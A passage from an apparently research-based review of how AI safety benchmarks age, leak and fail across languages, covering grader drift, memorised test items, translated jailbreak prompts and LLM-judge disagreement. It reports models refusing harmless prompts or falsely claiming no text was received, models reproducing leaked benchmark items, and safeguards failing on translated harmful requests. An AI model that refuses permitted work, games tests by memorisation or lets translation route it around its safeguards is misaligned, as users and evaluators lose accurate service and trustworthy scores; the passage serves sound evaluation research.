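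They also list ten requirements for a successor. Several would have prevented the problems above: each result should name a fixed version of the model, data and metric, outsiders should be able to inspect the classifier, no tool should both label training data and grade the models trained on it, and the service should be able to continue if any one funder leaves. Others concern what the score means, such as stating what the tool measures and under what conditions, reporting accuracy separately for each language, and showing how much human raters agree.

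In their assessment, no existing classifier meets even the two requirements of a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation service has a name ending in "latest", and the model behind that name may change. Open models such as Llama Guard take a written policy as part of their input, so a researcher can state exactly what counts as harmful. But the definition then depends on whoever writes the policy, and researchers rarely track versions of these policies.

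### Hate speech from 2017 to 2022

A grader that never changes can become less accurate because language changes. "Gammon", a word for ham, is now also a British political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether established tests can predict how well a model copes with such changes. It tested 20 models as classifiers of hate speech, the job a grader does in a harm benchmark. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-4o and included Perspective.

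In their first experiment, the models labelled English Reddit posts from a Singaporean collection, written between 2017 and 2022. The measure was the F1 score, calculated separately for each year. For the hateful label it is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

where a hit is a hateful post that the model labels hateful. A score of 1 means no errors, and 0 means no hits. Between 2017 and 2022, F1 on hateful posts fell for 15 of the 20 models, while F1 on harmless posts mostly rose. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that the models rely on older associations of words and miss newer ones.

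A simpler explanation for much of the decline is that hateful posts became rarer. F1 on hateful posts tends to fall when there are fewer of them to find and more harmless posts to flag by mistake. FLAN-T5-small scored 0 on hateful posts in every year, apparently because it called everything harmless. For such a model, F1 on harmless posts is 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of posts that are harmless. Its scores on harmless posts, 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29%.

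The last column below shows what each model would have scored in 2022 if its error rates had stayed at their 2017 levels and only the mix of posts had changed. These figures were calculated from the published scores and do not appear in *Hatevolution*.

| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 | F1 on hateful posts, 2022 | Expected in 2022 from the change in mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
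| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Perspective | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| mT0-large | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The change in mix accounts for all of mT0-large's decline, most of GPT-4o's and about half of FLAN-T5-xl's. Something else probably made the later posts harder for some models, but the experiment is weaker evidence of ageing than it appears from the raw scores. Every model with a known training cutoff had also been trained on text up to at least 2021, so few of the posts were written after the models' training data ended.

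The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they use a new word, such as "doomscrolling", or an older expression with the same meaning. A model should therefore give both sentences the same verdict. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. Most of the models that never changed their verdict gave every sentence the same label.

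If a harmless new word could change one verdict in ten, most graders would be unreliable in borderline cases. But models are often sensitive to wording even when the words are familiar, so the share of verdicts that change with new words doesn't measure the effect of novelty alone. Replacing the same terms with familiar synonyms would provide a baseline.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues then ranked the models on four established tests of hate speech detection and compared these rankings with those from their two experiments. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations with 90% confidence intervals.

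| Established test | Reddit posts, 2017–2022 | Sentences with new words |
|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) |

All eight intervals include zero, so the study does not show that a good result on an established test predicts either better or worse performance over time. Di Bonaventura and colleagues nevertheless read the results as a clear misalignment between established tests and performance over time. In the first column, a strong positive correlation looks unlikely, since no interval extends above 0.24. But many of the 20 models are different sizes or versions of the same model, so they provide less information than 20 unrelated models would, and the intervals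 understate the true uncertainty.

They also point out that the four established tests agree with one another, correlating at 0.36 on average. With 20 models, the 90% interval around a single correlation of that size would run from about −0.02 to 0.65. The contrast between tests that agree with one another and tests that fail to predict performance over time is therefore less clear than it looks.

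### Words that turn into insults, and back

*HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) provides material for a more direct test. Its lexicon lists 19 English words that gained an insulting sense and kept their ordinary one, such as "snowflake", "ratchet" and "karen". An automatic grader that treats "snowflake" as an insult will wrongly flag weather reports, and one that learned only the older sense will miss the insult.

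Franzese and colleagues began with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive words and kept those for which a dictionary recorded both a neutral and an offensive sense. After further filtering, 522 words remained. Two of Google's Gemini models then judged each word twice, once playing an early 20th-century linguist and once a present-day one. A word became a candidate if the verdicts differed between the two roles. The researchers checked the candidates by reading examples from American newspapers of 1770 to 1964 and from online posts of 2001 to 2024.

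The selection was unstable. Two runs of the same Gemini model shared only about 20% of the words they picked out, and runs of the two different models shared about 5%. Franzese and colleagues therefore pooled ten runs of each model, kept the 23 words that both models had found, and removed four by hand. The remaining 19 words are well supported, but the procedure may have missed many others, so we can't use the lexicon to estimate how often ordinary words become insults.

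All 19 words moved from neutral to insulting. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their newspaper sources, which rarely printed slurs and so would contain few traces of an insult that later became harmless. Members of a group do sometimes reclaim a slur and use it for themselves with pride, as many people have done with "queer". A grader with outdated knowledge is too strict about reclaimed slurs and too lenient about words that have become insults, such as "snowflake". These errors can cancel out in an average, so a stable unsafe rate doesn't prove that the grader's knowledge is current.

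The idea of harm can also change. Di Bonaventura and colleagues cite research showing that the meanings of harm-related words have broadened over the past 50 years. If more people come to regard a remark as harmful, a grader that applies its old definition correctly may give a verdict that most people would now reject. In the terms of Wallach and colleagues, a new slur means the instrument has to be updated to recognize another word, while a broader idea of harm means someone has to decide whether to adopt a new definition in the systematized concept.

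Tests of factual knowledge go out of date too. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) compared the answer keys of several such tests with current information. Depending on the test, between 24% and 64% of the answers to time-sensitive questions were out of date by July 2025. Researchers can find these errors by looking up current facts, such as who holds an office, but they have to ask people again to find out whether a label from 2020 still reflects what people consider harmful.

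### Models that have seen the test

Benchmarks are usually public, and developers train models on much of the public internet, so a model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four open base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Each model was given a few solved examples and one question from a benchmark, and could keep writing after it answered. Some went on to write other questions from the same benchmark, with the correct answers, although neither the questions nor the answers were in their input.

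Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with the official solutions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When every leaked question was counted as wrong, ERNIE fell from first to last among the four models, and its average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6. This correction is deliberately harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems anyway.

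None of the 20 benchmarks tests for harm, and a leak would affect a harm benchmark differently. A leaked harm prompt is usually just a request, without the answer that often accompanies a leaked maths problem, and training on that request alone does not teach a model to refuse. The greater risk comes in later training, when developers teach a model what to refuse and can include the public prompts or close variants of them. One developer interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) said that a prompt is valid only as long as nobody else has seen it, because models soon stop failing on published examples. This is one experienced person's judgement, and the interviews did not measure the effect.

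Training on such prompts isn't obviously cheating. A model that learned to refuse a request for a nerve agent because the request was in HarmBench does refuse it, as it should. The problem is that people use the model's unsafe rate on these prompts to predict how it will respond to the public, and the rate is a poor predictor if the model learned to refuse 400 particular requests.

The correction for leaked questions would also have to differ. Suppose a benchmark has 400 prompts, 100 of them leaked, and a model complies with 16 of the other 300 and none of the leaked ones. Its unsafe rate is 4%. Counting every leaked prompt as a failure would raise the rate to 29%, which is far too high for a model that refused all of them. Excluding the leaked prompts gives a fairer estimate of 5.3%.

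Deleting exact copies of test questions from the training data is not enough. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, online discussions of the questions and synthetic training data can carry the same information. A more practical check is to change the test slightly. On 89 coding tasks, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of its attempts at the original versions and in 62.5% after small changes to the requirements or the starting code. A harm benchmark could be checked in a similar way, by writing new requests for the same kinds of help and seeing whether the model still refuses them. If it refused far fewer of the new requests, this would suggest that it had learned the published prompts better than it had learned what makes a request harmful, provided that the new requests were no harder to recognise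 as harmful.

### Answers and harms that the test makers did not foresee

A scorer is designed for the answers that models give at the time. Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of any text, a limit that its documentation did not mention. The limit did not matter for the short continuations in RealToxicityPrompts. An assistant today may write 400 words, or about 2,400 characters. Perspective would score roughly the first fifth of that answer, so abuse in the last paragraph would not affect the score.

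Graders built for requests and answers can become outdated in a similar way. Older methods looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", so they counted an answer as harmful if the model declined in other words, for example by explaining the danger and suggesting where to get help. HarmBench's trained grader is more flexible, but Mazeika and colleagues could only check it on answers from models that existed by early 2024. Testing whether it does as well on newer models takes a few hundred new answers and people to label them.

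Prompt sets also miss harms that became common after their publication. The developer who spoke to Li and colleagues about published prompts cited bad advice on weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy. A list from a few years earlier might have no prompts about these drugs. A model's score would then be the same whether it always or never gave dangerous advice on them. Another developer, who works on mental health, described constantly trying to keep up with online communities that find new ways around safeguards.

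Li and colleagues interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, and only one of them updates his. He estimates an "expiration date" for every dataset he publishes, mainly because of leakage. The others had no plans for updates, and mentioned the cost, the difficulty of getting new data and not knowing whether anyone was using their benchmarks. The interviews show why developers may leave a benchmark unmaintained even when they know it is ageing. They can't establish how common this is, because there were only five participants, recruited largely through the interviewers' own contacts.

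The participants who worked in companies said they relied instead on internal evaluations, which draw on user logs, feedback and deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Companies revise these evaluations all the time but seldom publish them. Outsiders are therefore least able to inspect the most current tests or compare them from one year to the next.

### Comparable over the years, or relevant now

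The simplest remedy for a changing grader is to keep using the same version. The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open program for running benchmarks, gives every test a version number, which contributors must raise after any change that could affect results, so people can tell whether two scores are comparable. HarmBench's grader can be frozen completely, because anyone can download it and keep a copy. But a frozen grader also keeps its faults, and Perspective would still rate an Indonesian football club as toxic if Jigsaw had frozen it in 2020.

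For graders that do change, Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a control set, a collection of texts that the benchmark's operators score again whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the operators rescore all the earlier models, and they flag or remove any model that they can't rescore. They need to keep every model's answers for this, because subtracting the average change from the old scores wouldn't correct for changes that differ between models. In HELM, text-curie-001's share of toxic answers fell by 1.7 percentage points while most models' shares stayed the same. A control set can't show which version of the grader is right, so people have to label some of the texts to find out.

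Neither remedy helps with leaked prompts or missing harms, which require different prompts. Operators can keep the prompts secret, but then critics can't check whether the prompts cover the right harms or count as harmful at all. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because testing a company's model through its online service means sending the prompts to that company.

The alternative is to replace the prompts regularly. *SSP-Bench* (2026) compared results on freshly generated prompts with results on older, fixed safety tests. The correlations ranged from about 0.68 for one older test to −0.06 for another, which is indistinguishable from zero. The higher correlations suggest that some old tests still help predict how models will respond to new prompts. The test with the lowest correlation may be out of date, or it may always have measured something else.

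Scores on new prompts also can't be compared directly with earlier scores. Suppose model A had an unsafe rate of 10% on the 2024 prompts and model B has 8% on the 2026 prompts, so B looks slightly safer. If A is run on the 2026 prompts and gets 20%, the new prompts are harder and B is a much larger improvement than it seemed. If A gets 5%, B is the less safe of the two. This check requires access to A, and companies withdraw old models. Operators can instead reuse some prompts from one edition to the next to estimate how much harder the new ones are, as examination boards do, but the reused prompts have had the longest time to leak.

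Dynabench takes renewal further. In each round, people write examples that fool the current model, and developers train a new model on them, which becomes the next round's target. Meta started the project and transferred it to MLCommons, a non-profit organisation, in 2022. The method counters saturation by keeping a test difficult, but it has not been shown to keep a test current. *Hatevolution* included four models trained on one to four successive rounds of Dynabench. The model trained on a single round had the best average F1 on the Reddit posts (0.598, against 0.553 to 0.592 for the others), and its classifications changed least often in response to new words. The differences are small, but there is no sign that extra rounds helped. People trying to fool a model may write examples unlike what other people post. Comparisons can also be unfair to the targeted model, since every example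 was chosen for that model's weaknesses.

No single score can be both fully comparable with scores from 2020 and fully relevant to 2026. Benchmark operators could publish two scores. One would use a frozen set of prompts and a frozen grader to track trends. The other would use current prompts and a grader recently checked against human labels to inform decisions about models in use now. If the two scores diverged, reading the models' answers would help show whether the models or the test had changed. MLCommons already maintains its AILuminate safety benchmark in numbered versions, which shows that an organisation can take on this kind of work.

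Maintaining a benchmark is expensive, and the expense is ongoing. Hartmann and colleagues note that research grants run out long before a measuring tool stops needing maintenance, and they want professional societies to set up a permanent body with its own funding. Li and colleagues call for shared rules on when to revise or retire a benchmark, such as when nearly all models pass it or when its prompts no longer resemble what people ask. No such rules exist at present, and researchers can go on citing a benchmark for years after its makers have stopped maintaining it.

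## Does a score carry over to another language?

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which researchers translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4. The model's safeguards failed 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from, and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. GPT-4 is now outdated, but researchers still often translate an English prompt set, run it, and compare the rates of unsafe responses across languages.

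A gap between the two rates can have four causes. The model may understand a request in both languages but refuse it in only one. The translation may have changed what the request asks for. The model may be too weak in the language to understand the request or carry it out. The grader may make more mistakes in that language. Only the first cause is a difference in safeguards. The other three can raise or lower the unsafe rate, so even equal rates don't show that a model is equally safe in both languages.

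### Requests that change in translation

MultiJail is a widely used set of 315 harmful English requests with translations into nine languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" in one translation and "roofie a drink" had become "steal a drink" in another. A model that explains how to warm a car has not given a harmful answer. Native speakers rated all 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and judged 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed.

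Machine translation can be much worse. For *LinguaSafe*, a benchmark in 12 languages, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) checked samples of safety prompts that a language model had translated, and found errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay prompts. The error rates fell to 12% and 3% after a language model reviewed and rewrote the translations and people corrected them. Many of the errors may have left the request just as harmful, so we can't tell from these figures how much the errors would have changed the unsafe rate.

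Some translation tools also refuse to translate some prompts. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes switching to Google Translate after language models refused to translate many of the prompts. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) warns that dropping such failures without reporting them can bias a comparison. If the tool refuses the most blatant requests and they are dropped, the translated test is milder than the English original.

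An inexpensive check is back-translation, in which a second translator turns the prompt back into English and someone compares it with the original. This would catch a mistranslation like "warm a car". It can miss a sentence that is stiff or oddly formal in Bengali, because the translator may turn it into natural English. Only a fluent reader of Bengali will notice that nobody would ask the question that way.

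Zhang and colleagues estimated how much translation errors matter by extending item response theory, the method that Stewart and colleagues used on HarmBench. The probability of a safe answer becomes

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]))

As before, a is how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones. The model's general safety is θ, and δ is how much that safety changes in a given language. The request's difficulty in English is β. The language adds γ to the difficulty of every request and τ to that of this request alone. In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero. Many combinations of values could fit the same data, so Zhang and colleagues fixed the scale with 40 requests whose difficulty seemed the same in every language, and assumed that most values of τ are close to zero.

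A bad translation should produce an unusual τ. Overall, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the 50 most extreme values belonged to severely mistranslated prompts. So translation errors in MultiJail badly distort a few prompts but barely affect the average. This is reassuring only for translations of similar quality, and it is little evidence about a test where 71% of the prompts contain errors.

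An accurate translation can still change a request. Native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ. In 12, they found either something foreign to their culture, such as a reference to the FBI, or wording that had lost its threatening tone.

### Answers that neither comply nor refuse

A model that doesn't understand a request for forged exam results can't help forge them, and a scorer whose only labels are "safe" and "unsafe" counts the confused answer as safe. Suppose a model complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests in English and refuses the other 80. In another language, it complies with 20, refuses 30 and misunderstands 50. Its unsafe rate is 20% in both languages, but in the second it complies with 40% of the requests it understands, twice the share in English.

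Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) built *TukaBench* to make such cases visible. They machine-translated JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless lookalikes into seven African languages and had native speakers correct the translations. They also adapted the harmful requests to African settings and added 343 more, which writers in Nigeria wrote in English for later translation. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer to a harmful request as a refusal, a harmful answer or a deflection.

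Across 16 models, the average unsafe rate was about 16% in English and 17% in the African languages, but refusals fell from 78% to 63% and deflections rose from 6% to 20%. The unsafe rate went up for ten models and down for six, while deflections increased for all but one. The unsafe rate alone can be misleading. Grok 4.3's fell from 17.9% to 11.6%, but the model refused about as often (78.7% and 78.1%) and deflected three times as often.

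The pattern also holds when people grade the answers. For six of the languages, three native speakers labelled five models' answers to the same 50 harmful requests, and Akinode and colleagues took the majority verdict.

| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% |
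| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

Amharic ranks as the safest language in the table because it has the lowest unsafe rate, but the models also refused least often in Amharic. Swahili had a higher unsafe rate and four times as many refusals. Amharic has more digital text than several of the other languages, and Akinode and colleagues suspect that its script is the reason, since models split it into many more tokens than they need for Latin letters.

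Deflection can reflect evasion as well as incomprehension. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of the harmful requests in English, which it surely understood, so some of its deflections were probably evasive or partial answers. Harmless prompts are a useful control, since a model has less reason to evade them. DeepSeek 3.2 deflected 11% of the harmless prompts in English, 16% in Swahili and 47% in Amharic, an increase that is hard to explain except by trouble with the language. The absolute levels are somewhat suspect, though, because GPT-5.2 reportedly refused 72% of the harmless prompts in English, which suggests a problem with the grading.

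Refusals can also result from misunderstanding. *IndicJR* (2026) found in its South Asian tests that some models declined harmless tasks by wrongly claiming that they had received no text. A scorer that looks for refusals would count these responses as caution.

When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the African-language requests, as many bilingual speakers do, GPT-4o's deflections fell by 8 percentage points and its harmful answers by 2, so better understanding led mostly to refusals. A newer version of a model, however, can deflect less and give more harmful answers. On the Amharic versions of the Nigerian writers' requests, Grok 3 deflected 50% and gave harmful answers to 13%, while Grok 4.3 deflected 27%, refused more often, and gave harmful answers to 18%. A developer who tracked only the unsafe rate would conclude that the newer model was worse and miss the increase in refusals.

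### Models that are stricter outside English

Some models produce unsafe output most often in English, although safeguards are usually expected to weaken as a language's resources shrink. Zhang and colleagues ran every MultiJail request ten times on each of 61 configurations of models from five companies, and 22 configurations failed most often in English. These included all 16 configurations of Grok, whose unsafe rate averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. The 61 configurations are the same few models at different sampling settings, so the result is evidence about certain model families and doesn't show that a third of all models fail most often in English.

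This result could have arisen because Grok didn't understand the requests, so Zhang and colleagues had another model check Grok's answers for failures of understanding. It found them in only 2.2% of the answers, and correcting for them changed the unsafe rate by less than one percentage point. The researchers also read 300 pairs of requests and answers, and found detailed help in English and short refusals in low-resource languages.

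That result can be consistent with the 20% deflection rate in TukaBench, because the two studies tested mostly different languages and a model can handle Swahili and Bengali well but struggle with Igbo. The only African language in MultiJail is Swahili, which had the fewest deflections in the native speakers' labels. Akinode and colleagues also counted as a deflection every answer that neither complied nor refused, a broader category than answers showing incomprehension.

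TukaBench also gives results by language for more recent models. The table covers the 343 requests by the Nigerian writers and shows the share of harmful answers before the slash and the share of deflections after it.

| Language | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.3% / 7.6% | 19.8% / 10.2% | 23.6% / 3.2% |
| Swahili | 10.8% / 5.2% | 11.9% / 15.2% | 19.5% / 6.7% |
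| Hausa | 9.6% / 8.2% | 13.4% / 11.4% | 16.3% / 9.4% |
| Xhosa | 11.4% / 7.0% | 13.4% / 18.1% | 14.9% / 12.2% |
| Chichewa | 14.9% / 9.3% | 11.4% / 14.0% | 14.0% / 11.9% |
| Yoruba | 16.3% / 9.4% | 10.5% / 12.8% | 18.9% / 12.9% |
| Igbo | 13.7% / 9.9% | 8.2% / 12.5% | 16.0% / 10.8% |
| Amharic | 11.9% / 31.2% | 16.3% / 34.4% | 18.4% / 27.4% |

GPT-5.2 has a higher unsafe rate in all seven African languages than in English, while the other two models have a lower one. In Igbo, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 79% of the requests, against 70% in English, so its lower unsafe rate there reflects more refusals as well as more deflections. In Amharic it refused only 49%. GPT-4.1 labeled the responses, and its labels matched the native speakers' majority verdict in 80% of cases in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic, so small differences between rows mean little. The rates also don't allow a fair comparison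 between companies, because the writers discarded requests that GPT-5.2 refused too easily.

Evidence from inside smaller models supports the traditional worry. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded a model's internal activity on harmful and on safe English prompts and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, r_en, that earlier work links to refusal. They repeated the subtraction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili to get r_lang, and calculated how much of the English direction it retained:

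retained share = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

A result of 100% would mean that the distinction between harmful and safe prompts is fully present along the English direction. Of the 12 pairs of model and language in one table, all but Swahili in Llama, at 27%, were below 10%, and several were negative. Rewriting the literal translations in locally natural language made little difference, which suggests that clumsy wording wasn't the main problem.

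Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models understand the harmful ideas but don't connect them to refusal. But a model that understood very little Twi might produce the same numbers, and a model might also refuse through some mechanism that the English direction doesn't capture. The method measures a model's internal state rather than its answers, so it avoids grading errors but can't show how often the model would cause harm.

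### When the grader reads one language better

Perspective gives higher toxicity scores to German than to other languages. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Toxic Bias*, partly by comparing German tweets with their English translations. The German versions scored 8.5% higher on average, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*. A website that used Perspective's scores to moderate tweets would act against four times as many in German as in English translation.

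A small difference in the average can have such a large effect because moderation depends on a threshold. Most tweets score well below it, so few exceed it in English, and a modest upward shift can push many more above it. RealToxicityPrompts applies a threshold to the same scores, so a model's German answers would look more toxic than equivalent English ones. A comparison between two models in German might still be fair if the bias affected both equally.

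Translation could have softened the English tweets and made German look worse than it is, but that is unlikely to explain all of the bias, because Nogara and colleagues found the same bias with various translations, topics and sources of text.

Grading errors are especially clear in mathematics tests because the right answers aren't in dispute. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma 27B scored 45.2% on a Bengali test because the scoring program couldn't read the Bengali numerals in its answers. Once the program converted them, the score rose to 91.2%. Converting numerals wouldn't fix a harm grader, but the example shows that grading alone can produce a large gap between languages.

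Translating the answers into English and grading them again can reveal grading errors. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) did this and found that grading in the original language hadn't caused the differences it reported. But a translator can tone down an insult or turn gibberish into a plausible sentence. Having native speakers grade the original answers avoids that problem. People also need to grade a sample of the English answers, because a 20% grading error rate in Hindi explains a gap only if the rate in English is different. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) included that comparison, with 400 answers each in English, Chinese and Hindi.

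### A six-language test on a laptop

A small experiment from September 2026 shows how hard a gap is to interpret when none of these checks is complete. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) machine-translated 100 HarmBench requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, then sent the English originals and the translations to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A classifier, Llama Guard 3 1B, labelled the answers. The test took about two hours on a laptop.

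Gaikwad had to discard the 25 requests for copyrighted text. The model reproduced English song lyrics but can't write fluent Yoruba lyrics, so its failures in Yoruba didn't show that it was refusing the requests.

On the other 75 requests, the classifier flagged no answers in English and 35 of 375 in the other five languages (9.3%), with between five and eight in each. A one-sided Fisher test gives p = 0.0013, the probability of a split at least this lopsided if language made no difference. The evidence is weaker than that, because the test treats the 375 answers as independent when they come from the same 75 requests, each translated into five languages. Even so, Tagalog alone, with five flagged answers out of 75 against none in English, would give a p-value of about 0.03.

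The classifier is therefore a bigger worry than chance, because it is small and no native speaker checked its labels. If it wrongly flagged one in eleven harmless answers outside English, that error alone could have produced the whole gap. Poor translation seems a less likely cause, because when Gaikwad repeated the calculation using only requests on which two translation systems roughly agreed, no language's rate moved by more than 2.4 percentage points. Gaikwad did not run a similar check on the classifier.

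Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and says it can't show how much each possible cause contributed to the gap. He treats the rates as a lower bound because other research found that English-centred safety classifiers do worse on localized prompts, but false alarms could have made the measured rates too high. He also suggests that the fall from GPT-4's 79% in 2023 is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. The two studies used different models, requests and methods, so comparing them can't show how much safer models have become.

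### Translated, adapted and native-written tests

A major advantage of translated tests is that models get the same requests in every language. For *IndicSafe*, a careful example, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) had researchers with regional expertise write 500 prompts in English about matters such as caste, religion and health, including 125 harmless ones. Native speakers translated the prompts into 12 South Asian languages. Ten models answered them, and GPT-4o labelled each answer safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous.

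Their main finding is that a model's answers to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. Agreement across all 12 is a very strict standard, so this low figure doesn't imply near-total inconsistency. If each answer independently had an 84% chance of receiving the prompt's usual label, all 12 would match about 12% of the time. The measure also counts a polite refusal in Tamil and a harmless answer in Urdu as a disagreement, though neither does any damage.

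Some of the disagreement may come from randomness in the models' answers rather than from language. A model might get different labels if it answered the same Hindi prompt 12 times. Zhang and colleagues found that answers varied more between runs in low-resource languages, so a single run is less reliable in those languages. Repeated runs in one language would provide a baseline to compare with the 12.8%.

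Adapted tests change names, places and institutions to suit the language's speakers. In TukaBench, adapted requests drew more harmful answers than literal translations did. Akinode and colleagues infer that tests relying on translation alone underestimate the risk. The English versions of the same requests show that language only partly explains the difference.

| Model | Original requests, English | Adapted requests, English | Original requests, African average | Adapted requests, African average |
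|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.0% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.0% | 11.0% | 4.4% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 9.3% |

The African averages here are calculated from the published results for the seven languages. Adaptation raised the unsafe rate in English for all three models, and for Claude and Grok the increase was larger in English than in the African languages. The adapted requests were more detailed than the originals and not exactly equivalent to them. They may have exposed failures that the originals missed, but comparing translated and adapted Swahili requests can't show that the use of Swahili causes the difference in unsafe rates.

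Native-written tests use text that speakers of each language wrote themselves. LinguaSafe combines such text with translated and adapted prompts, 45,000 in all. Only four of the nine models in its main results scored best in English. On its vulnerability score, where lower is better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai, 14.0 in English and 28.3 in Hungarian. Ning and colleagues found that the model was oversensitive to harmless material in Thai, so its low score there partly reflects excessive caution.

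These models are older, but a more serious limitation is that the scores are hard to compare across languages. Part of the material is native to each language, so the Hungarian and Thai tests are not the same. If Claude scores worse in Hungarian, the language may be harder for it, or the Hungarian prompts may be harder. A native-written test gives better evidence about how a model treats speakers of one language, but makes it harder to tell whether the model treats speakers of another language differently.

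*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them for safety and 10 for general ability. Of the 37, 25 mixed several kinds of material, eight were entirely native-written, two were entirely translated and two were synthetic. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 general-ability benchmarks.

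Mustafa and Wu also scored every benchmark on qualities such as its use of native material. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the new scores matched the originals only 51% of the time, and the weighted kappa for native material was just 0.21. They then tightened the definitions and revised the scores, but small differences between benchmarks in their table still mean little, and the counts of benchmark types are more informative.

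Cost explains some of the reliance on translation. The makers of RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts in 28 languages, paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its material. Native authorship doesn't guarantee good coverage either. About two-thirds of the people who wrote prompts for AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark, came from Egypt. Mustafa and Wu recommend combining translated and native material and reporting results for each language. A benchmark could use translated prompts checked by native speakers to compare languages, and native prompts to find failures that prompts first written in English would miss. Separate scores for the two sets would keep differences between prompts from being mistaken for differences in safety.

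A good score in a language may not apply to everyone who speaks it. On IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark cited by Mustafa and Wu, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian and in local languages such as Javanese. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 27 safety benchmarks, and 18 did not account for dialect, informal speech or language mixing.

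## Can automated judges be trusted across languages and kinds of harm?

GPT-4.1's labels in TukaBench matched those of native speakers far more often in Swahili than in Amharic, so part of any gap between the two languages' scores may come from the grading. An LLM judge's accuracy may also depend on the kind of harm, since bomb-making instructions are easier to recognise than bad financial advice.

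### Six judges and six questions

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistent automated judges are across languages and kinds of harm. One set of 300 requests sought advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as whom to hire, and a second set of 56 concerned violence, extremism, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o-mini answered them all in English, and the researchers used Google Translate to translate the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

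Six models then judged each answer, marking yes or no for whether it refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, included warnings, and considered cultural cues in the request. The table shows the lowest and highest agreement among the judges across the six languages, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Question | Violence and other overt harms | Advice and automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
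| Refusal | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.05 to 0.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.66 to 0.78 | 0.19 to 0.37 |
| Explanation | 0.52 to 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Warnings | 0.46 to 0.65 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
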